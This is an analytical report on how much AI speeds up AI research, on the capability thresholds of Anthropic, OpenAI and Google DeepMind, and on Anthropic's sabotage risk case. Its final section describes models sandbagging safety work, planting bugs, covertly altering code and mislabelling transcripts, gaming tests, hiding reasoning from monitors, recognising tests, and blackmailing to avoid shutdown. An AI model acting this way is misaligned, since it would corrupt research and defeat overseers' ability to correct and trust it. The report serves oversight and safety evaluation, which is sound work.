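Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose extra computing and better methods each used to double effective compute once a year, for two doublings in total. Twice that pace would be four doublings a year. If training compute still grows at its old rate, it supplies one of them, so better methods must supply the other three and are improving three times as fast as before. If computing had contributed half as much as methods, methods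 would be improving 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, as in the half-and-half model of research effort. With no extra computing, labour must then speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, which is 4 times for a twofold improvement and 9 times for a threefold one.

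The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI must help more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this the uplift is perhaps 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

Cotra's tenfold uplift refers to speed, as if each researcher could do ten days of work for every day that passed. Hiring ten times as many researchers would rarely produce ten times as much valuable work, because people have to coordinate and some tasks can't be divided.

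Her argument rests on these assumptions:

- A slope twice as steep on the index means that effective compute is growing twice as fast.
- Training compute has kept growing at its old rate. METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause supports this.
- Labour and experiments matter equally, and more of one can make up for less of the other.
- Computing for experiments has also kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic moved computing into experiments from other uses, researchers would need less help from AI.
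- The human workforce has not grown unusually fast. The researcher who named hiring as the biggest factor would presumably disagree.
- Ideas have become harder to find quickly enough to raise the required uplift noticeably within months.

The result is very sensitive to some of these. The table repeats her first two steps with different inputs, assuming that methods and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress. It leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

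| Speed-up in capabilities | Uplift if labour counts for two-thirds of research | Uplift if labour counts for half | Uplift if labour counts for one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

In every case the uplift is larger than the speed-up in capabilities, which supports Cotra's general point, but how much larger is much less certain. The last column corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing. If the calculation implies that AI made researchers 27 times faster, it may be more sensible to conclude that AI didn't cause the whole speed-up.

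Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the Anthropic staff's own estimate of about 12. It is mildly encouraging that two rough methods give similar answers. But reasonable inputs give estimates from about 2 to 27, so the agreement could easily be luck, and the staff's estimate has its own problems.

### What developers believe about their own speed

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

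Even accurate answers might not measure research progress. Someone who can write a plotting tool in ten minutes instead of two hours has sped up that task twelvefold, but without AI they might never have written the tool, because it wasn't worth two hours. People also move towards tasks that agents do well, so the tasks they have in mind when they answer may not be the ones that hold research back.

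Anthropic's earlier surveys gave lower numbers. A forum user, wunan, posted figures from one of the company's reports in which heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. When a later survey gave a figure of 4 for Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define precisely what the figure measured and to give its own view of the true value. It also suggested that a third party run such surveys. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, similarly thought the survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options, and question framing, and because it is generally hard to get calibrated answers.

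A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 showed that difficulty. Experienced open-source developers worked on issues in their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

The trial is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 12, but not to dismiss it. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their true uplift would be a little over 8. Their error could well be larger, since a twelvefold speed-up is much harder to judge than a change of 20 per cent. But the slowdown in the trial came partly from inexperience with the tools, which is not much of a problem at Anthropic.

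Models have improved a great deal since then, and METR's follow-up found that the newer ones probably do speed developers up, but the trial no longer worked properly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain work, because they expected AI to speed it up. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 per cent of developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too low.

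Agents also make time a worse measure of productivity. Suppose a developer runs agents on five tasks at once and finishes all of them in five hours. If each task would have taken an hour by hand, measuring each task's time from start to finish makes AI look five times slower, even if the developer spent most of those five hours doing something else.

METR (2026) has since designed a larger survey to ask developers how much more value they produce because of AI tools. This is closer to the right question, because using AI to build something a developer would never have built by hand can count as hours saved even if the result is worth little. METR also asks how developers divide their time and how much money they would accept to give up the tools. The answers are still self-assessments, but naming a price takes more thought than clicking an emoji.

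### What eight times as much code implies

Records of finished work avoid self-deception. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what an eightfold increase would mean for research (Kwa, 2026). He presents the result as his own opinion, which some colleagues disagree with, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

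Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time writing code and that AI hasn't sped up the other half, which includes thinking, discussion and writing. The simplest model gives coding and everything else equal weight, just as Cotra's model weights labour and experiments equally. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa finds that the estimate stays close to 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers will spend less time coding once it becomes quick. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding much faster, at least 23 times as fast in an extreme case, and the hours they save go into other research. If code is a good substitute, they will spend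 more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

The bigger problem is that a line of code written with AI may be worth less than one written by hand. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as long, near the middle of that range, the estimate falls to about 2.1. Some of the code may also do things that hardly matter. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, suggested that if AI's code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had very little value, the real increase in code would be closer to 2.5-fold, which means an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

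Longer code probably can't explain the whole trend. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa doubts that newer models write much wordier code. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI help with other parts of research would raise that figure.

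Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is well below Cotra's 10, though the two were made about half a year apart. By Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. Cotra's estimate therefore holds only if AI is also speeding up much of the rest of research, such as choosing experiments and analysing results. Applying Cotra's first two steps to Kwa's 2.5, with labour and experiments equally important, gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3. That result would not have surprised METR, but it would make the acceleration much smaller than the headline figure.

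### Measurements that would narrow the range

METR's figures are good evidence that progress by Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks has accelerated. They are weaker evidence about the cause, and they provide little evidence about work whose quality is hard to judge. Epoch AI likewise warns that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In AI research, those tasks include choosing which problem to study and deciding whether a model is safe.

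Companies could collect much better data fairly cheaply. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which would test the assumptions behind the competing estimates. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether they have moved towards or away from coding, which Kwa has to infer. Figures for how a company divides its computing power would show whether experiments got a growing share. They would also show the split between capabilities and safety, which METR could not check. Knowing the proportion of research spending that goes to computing rather than staff would help to choose between the columns in the table of uplifts.

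Companies should also measure safety and capabilities teams separately. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure. An average uplift of 5 could mean that both kinds of work are going five times faster, or that capabilities research has sped up by much more than that and safety research hardly at all. Companies could start with separate staff surveys, which take little effort. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be more convincing, if researchers would still agree to work without it.

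Other metrics concern supervision: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, how often it tries to subvert its instructions, and how many of its errors reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues recommend reading these metrics together. A company may have good reason to trust AI with more important decisions, but doing so while defects in AI-produced work are rising would be alarming.

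None of this requires a company to publish its research methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry. This would answer much of Anthropic's objection to disclosure. But an industry total could hide one company whose research was accelerating much faster than everyone else's, so someone outside that company would still need to see its figures and have the authority to act on them.

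## The thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves

AI companies began publishing their own rules for dangerous capabilities in 2023. METR counted twelve such policies in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. The three dangers they covered most often were automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattacks. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

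A company can base its threshold for automated research on what a model can do, how fast progress has been, or how fast it expects progress to be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use a different combination of these criteria.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reaches its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

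- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

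In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of its methods each used to triple in a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

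Anthropic separates what it plans to do at the threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' aims, and risk reports that at least one outsider reviews. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, an approach it calls "eyes on everything".

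The industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, and no thief, even one backed by a state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. By then AI may have done much of the research behind this argument, so Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

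Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if other companies do not. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make the argument, or if all its close competitors can make the argument and it has not matched their precautions. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to the definitions METR collected from the framework's second version, High capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while Critical ones create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it must have them during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

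OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that models improve by a full generation, such as from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and that this pace continues for several months.

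OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI must have strong security controls. For the Critical level, the second version does not specify adequate safeguards, and it commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified them.

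X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the Critical threshold in another area, cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to speed up their work and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

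Google DeepMind responds to these levels with tighter security against model theft, especially at the automation level, and with a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its internal councils review safety cases before public launches and, for advanced research capabilities, before large-scale internal deployment.

### Applying the three definitions to one developer

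Suppose a developer's effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and has grown 81-fold in the past year. Training compute only tripled, so better methods supplied the remaining factor of 27. Everyone at the company agrees that AI agents caused the faster growth. But people still choose the research problems, and the models could not replace the staff.

This developer has crossed Anthropic's threshold, provided that the trend looks likely to speed up further. It has almost certainly reached OpenAI's High threshold, because models that double the pace of progress must be at least as useful as a good assistant. It is still far from Critical, because a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would now take 10, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires 4. It has probably reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level. The word "substantially" in that definition is open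 to interpretation, but an earlier version of the framework gave a doubling as an example.

Small changes to the example produce other disagreements:

| The developer's situation | Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Google DeepMind: acceleration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled because of AI | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely | No | Probably |
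| The company expects AI to double progress next year but has not seen it yet | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| Progress is steady but would be half as fast without AI | No | No | No |
| Progress has been five times as fast for six months because of AI | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |

None of the three policies would require the developer to halt because of the doubling alone. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's would require it to improve security. Anthropic's would have it complete a list of projects and show a risk report to an outsider.

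Thresholds that measure the pace of progress have a serious gap. If IFP is right that automation might only keep the present trend going, a company could depend on AI for half of its progress, with few people checking the work, and never cross such a threshold. The definitions based on ability would apply eventually, but only once AI could replace a whole research staff or team, or surpass human researchers.

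### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version does not include the entry-level threshold.

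In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research before fully automating it.

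METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. After Anthropic revised its presentation of the survey, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised no further objection to how the evidence was presented, but METR still thought the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

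Anthropic then revised the definition twice. The rewritten policy had referred to AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice as much output from each researcher. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities, which is much harder to double than researchers' output if Cotra is right that researchers must speed up several-fold before progress doubles. In July the company specified that steady progress would not meet the definition, reasoning that the trend might well continue without accelerating if AI's contribution only offset a slowdown from other causes.

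Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, put the company just below the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

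METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 per cent. In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

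Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

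In a document dated the day before the declaration, Anthropic said it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. This is compatible with the declaration, which was about the pace of progress across models, while the document was about a single model. Anthropic therefore reached its threshold through acceleration without full automation, a possibility that METR had found the February report did not address.

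Including expected progress in the definition was sensible because scores for finished models show how fast research was going some months earlier, so a company that waits for a doubling to appear in those scores will act late. But outsiders can't check expectations as they can measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Four days before the declaration, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

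### What changed in practice

The declaration had few visible consequences in its first weeks. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. The company has not announced a pause, and its policy did not require one. The policy's delay commitments apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is about to reach the same level, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the risk under control, and it is unlikely to have either.

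It is also unclear which of the stricter rules now apply. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The delay commitments use the same term. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its rate of progress, but it says its newest model has not met it. On a literal reading, then, Anthropic has no model that triggers these rules. But under the policy, the threshold is also meant to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, so Anthropic could reasonably apply the rules anyway, and it should say whether it will.

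Some of the work planned for this threshold began earlier. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched its ambitious security projects. It had also promised to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as all the outsiders it pays for reporting them. In October, almost three months early, the company judged that it had met this goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company compared with reward programmes run between April and September.

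This is real progress on misuse, but the goal covered only the filters that stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It does little about the danger particular to automated research, which is that a model could corrupt the work it does for the company. "Eyes on everything" is much more relevant to that danger. The company warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, parts of the process may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. A complete set of logs would therefore help only if people, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, can interpret them.

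### Self-certification

Each company applies its own definition to its own data and then decides whether it must take expensive measures. Critics of OpenAI's framework point out that the company's report on GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological risks, cybersecurity, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none for self-improvement. The critics want an independent body to decide when a company has crossed the threshold.

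Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, it excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, gives the trust a veto over its choice of reviewer, and lets reviewers criticise its redactions in public. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports and can raise concerns.

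METR's work in 2026 suggests that outside review is worth having even though reviewers do not decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold or what it does next. Without METR's review, the public would have known only that the acceleration was less than twofold in July, not that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

### Vague requirements

OpenAI's Critical level is hard to measure as well as hard to reach. The framework does not precisely define a generation of models or specify how many months count as "several". If "several" means six, the company could make progress that would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator applied. Even for algorithmic efficiency, a relatively well-studied trend, one published estimate of the doubling time ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Critics propose a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when METR's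 50 per cent time horizon passes two months.

If the newest models have a horizon of about a working week, two months is roughly three doublings away, and at METR's recent rate they would reach it in the autumn of 2027. With such a rule, everyone could see the threshold approaching, but METR already struggles to measure such long horizons. A company could halt because of one faulty set of tasks, or carry on because nobody had timed enough month-long tasks.

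The safeguards are also vague, because a developer and its critics can disagree about what counts as a "strong argument". Anthropic acknowledges this problem but says its earlier lists of specific controls were too rigid, because nobody yet knows in detail which precautions such advanced systems will need. This is a fair reason to leave some things open, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had committed to producing the argument itself instead of recommending that the industry do so.

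### Moving thresholds

Critics also suspect that companies will change a threshold when they get close to it. *Responsible scaling* was supposed to prevent this by fixing the response in advance. But *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique of the 2024 version, argues that even the original policy let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too cautious, and that the update replaced fixed tests with the judgement of the company's leaders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects any leading company to modify or ignore a threshold it has technically crossed if the model seems harmless, and to act cautiously with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to honour thresholds even when they seem not to matter, because otherwise they are not really commitments.

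The most important change was to Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In December 2025 METR listed Anthropic among eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. Since February 2026 Anthropic's formal commitment to delay has depended on what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would determine how fast the field moves, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Critics reply that these problems were foreseeable, and that the earlier policy read as an unconditional promise.

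OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. Each company can thus have a reasonable excuse for relaxing its rules, and relaxing them may give another company the same excuse.

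*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, defends revising the policies. It describes them partly as a way to make companies work urgently on precautions, which they can do without unbreakable promises as long as falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic says that its threshold, which it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, has been hard to define. Some of its revisions look like attempts to fix real ambiguities.

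Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold in July, but in November it declared the threshold met instead of narrowing the definition again, which is some evidence against the suspicion. However, the declaration had little downside for the company, because its policy no longer required it to stop. A better test will come when honouring a threshold would delay an important model.

### A common threshold

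Common minimum thresholds are an obvious remedy if companies weaken their rules because competitors have weaker ones. In 2026, researchers proposed such thresholds for biological misuse, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They argue that the current differences between companies' thresholds make it hard for outsiders to compare requirements or tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, and could lead to a race to the bottom.

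For misuse, the proposal starts by estimating expected harm. As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, that the model raises each person's chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million, and that each success would kill a million people. The model would then cause 9,000 expected deaths a year. If limiting access to vetted users reduced the number of people who would try to ten, the figure would fall to 90. Regulators could set a limit on expected harm and work out which abilities would exceed it under each kind of release.

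For automated AI research, the proposal uses the observed rate of AI progress instead of a limit on expected harm. Faster research causes harm only indirectly, depending on which capabilities it produces, who gets them and whether precautions keep up. Estimates of each of these could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so a limit on expected harm would mostly reflect the estimator's assumptions. The pace of progress is much easier to measure, and it indicates how quickly other dangers could arrive and how much time people would have to respond.

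Forethought's earlier paper *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* also suggested a threshold based on pace: AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. At that pace, a company that normally halves the computing power needed for a given result each year would halve it three times in a year, an eightfold gain. Forethought judged that this would probably require AI that could automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks. The suggested multiples are two for Anthropic, three for Forethought and five for OpenAI, though they measure slightly different things.

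Companies that adopted the same multiple would also need the same baseline and the same measure of acceleration. Anthropic would be well below a threshold of two or well above it, depending on which of METR's analyses was used. If each company used its own past as the baseline, a company that had recently progressed slowly would cross the threshold sooner than an equally capable competitor. An industry-wide baseline would avoid this.

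The pace of progress is also only a rough guide to danger. A company that has doubled its pace but whose staff check all the important work may be safer than one that has kept its old pace and checks almost nothing. And because the proposal relies on observed progress, it would take effect later than Anthropic's threshold, which also counts expected progress. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. For example, an observed speed-up of 1.5 times could require an outside review of the company's forecasts before the company has to decide whether it expects a doubling.

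## Anthropic's written case that its models can be trusted with research work

A model that does AI research needs access to a company's code, its computing power and the training of its next model. A misaligned model can misuse all three. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The definition excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help.

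Sabotaged research can look like ordinary bad research. Suppose a model tests a new way of detecting deception in AI systems, and a bug makes the method appear useless, so the team abandons it. Finding the bug later wouldn't settle whether the model had planted it, because programmers often write such bugs by accident.

A misaligned model could work slightly below its ability on many safety tasks, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging. This takes little skill, but the model has to do it repeatedly. It could instead tamper with a few important experiments, which requires much better judgement about which experiments matter.

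Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed related behaviour in simulations, where AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that current models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary work.

### Why training might reward the appearance of honesty

In 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that ordinary training could produce a model with a reason to deceive its developers. She imagines a company that trains one neural network on many kinds of work, from software to forecasting, and rewards it when people rate the results highly. The model becomes good enough to do science. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

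1. People who rate the work make predictable mistakes. For example, they may prefer a report of a clean success to an honest report of a muddled result.
2. A model that is honest only when honesty scores well will therefore earn more reward than one that is always honest.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so a model that understands how people rate it may learn to aim for the rating itself. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
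4. When people catch a deception and penalise it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid the deceptions that people catch. The company sees the same good behaviour either way.
5. Once many copies of the model do research faster than people can follow, the model no longer needs to please them. It may get more of what it wants by taking control of the process that rates it.

Training can favour honesty even when raters are far from perfect and reward some work that only looks good. If an undetected false claim earns one extra point and a detected one loses ten, false claims raise the average score only when raters catch fewer than one in eleven. However, this calculation assumes that the model can't tell which false claims raters will catch. If it can tell, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the ones they will miss, and there are many of these in research because a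 wrong explanation can go unnoticed for months.

It is much less certain that a model trained to earn reward will come to have reward as its goal. A model might learn to be honest while it is too weak to fool anyone, and stay honest as it becomes more capable. Or it might learn separate shortcuts for separate tasks, with no goal that connects them. Anthropic found something like the second pattern in Opus 4, which sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the underlying problem. In its audits and monitoring, the company found no sign that this had grown into broader deception. But a model that was good at deception would also leave few signs, so this evidence is reassuring only if Opus 4 was too weak to hide what it was doing.

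Cotra's conclusion depends on the assumption, indicated in her title, that the company takes only basic precautions. It fails if raters are good enough to make honesty the model's best strategy, if training produces honest aims anyway, or if developers can detect bad aims or stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He later helped write Anthropic's pilot report, which argues that a real model was safe enough on such grounds.

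### The pilot report

The pilot report is a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind's framework requires. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write safety cases too. A safety case is more useful than a list of test results because it shows what its conclusion depends on, so critics can challenge a specific step.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the exercise as practice for future obligations. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such an argument. The case makes three general claims about the model:

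- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic supports its claim about reliability by noting that Opus 4 tends to get two- and three-digit sums wrong and call software functions that don't exist. To test whether the model could conceal a task, Anthropic gave it a harmless main task and a secret harmful one. When allowed to write out its reasoning first, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic was not very confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results.

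The claim about goals rests mainly on an audit that included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human conversation with Opus 4. In extreme simulated situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but it nearly always described its actions openly. In one automated part of the audit, it showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5 per cent of conversations, and its behaviour changed little when it did.

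Because the general claims don't rule out every danger, the report also examines nine pathways by which sabotage could set up a catastrophe. It rates how often a model would have to misbehave, how difficult the actions would be, and how strongly various factors count against them. These five pathways bear most directly on AI research:

| Pathway | Actions it would require | Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals |
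|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging across safety research | Frequent and simple | Strong |
| Tampering with selected safety research | Rare and complex | Moderate |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rare and complex | Moderate |
| Corrupting a successor's training data | Moderately frequent and moderately complex | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderately frequent and complex | Moderate |

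The model's lack of dangerous goals is more reassuring where sabotage would take many actions, because a single odd episode would not be enough to carry it out. Monitoring and the model's limited abilities provide much of the remaining reassurance. Anthropic concludes that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its staff could not agree on a numerical probability.

The parts of this argument support one another. If a model can't plan anything complicated in secret, its behaviour in tests is probably genuine, and fairly simple monitoring will probably catch any misbehaviour. The argument's weakness is that it depends so heavily on the model's incompetence. The claim about tens of minutes doesn't hold for models that can finish tasks that take a person a working week, so Opus 4's safety case no longer applies to them.

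### What METR accepted and disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but disputes parts of the reasoning. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

One significant dispute is whether Opus 4 could pursue hidden aims without revealing them in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that it could not. METR thought that a model might be able to conceal its aims without any written reasoning, particularly if training had discouraged it from writing down bad intentions.

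METR raised a related doubt about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing. In that case the audit would show how the model behaves when tested, and the 5 per cent figure would cover only the cases where its recognition was obvious. In this audit, Anthropic made little use of methods that examine a model's internals, though it expected them to offer firmer assurance in future.

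The remaining significant issue is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting its training data. METR pointed out that, without precautions, even current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage.

METR thought the report concentrated on badly executed experiments and neglected how a model could influence the direction of research. This is one of the minor issues, but it matters more as assistants become scientists. A model that repeatedly recommends unpromising questions could waste months of a safety team's time without a single bug or false result. People would notice the problem only if they disagreed with the model's judgement, which is harder to check than its code.

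METR also doubted whether the tests of Anthropic's audit methods were hard enough. Auditors had found flaws that researchers planted in models, but these flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them is weak evidence that the same methods would find a rare flaw.

The review turned up an important factual error. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model penalised for writing down a bad intention may stop writing it down but keep the intention, so the error affected evidence that much of the case relied on. Anthropic blames internal miscommunication. It has revised the report and, in newer models, moved away from training that puts pressure on the chain of thought.

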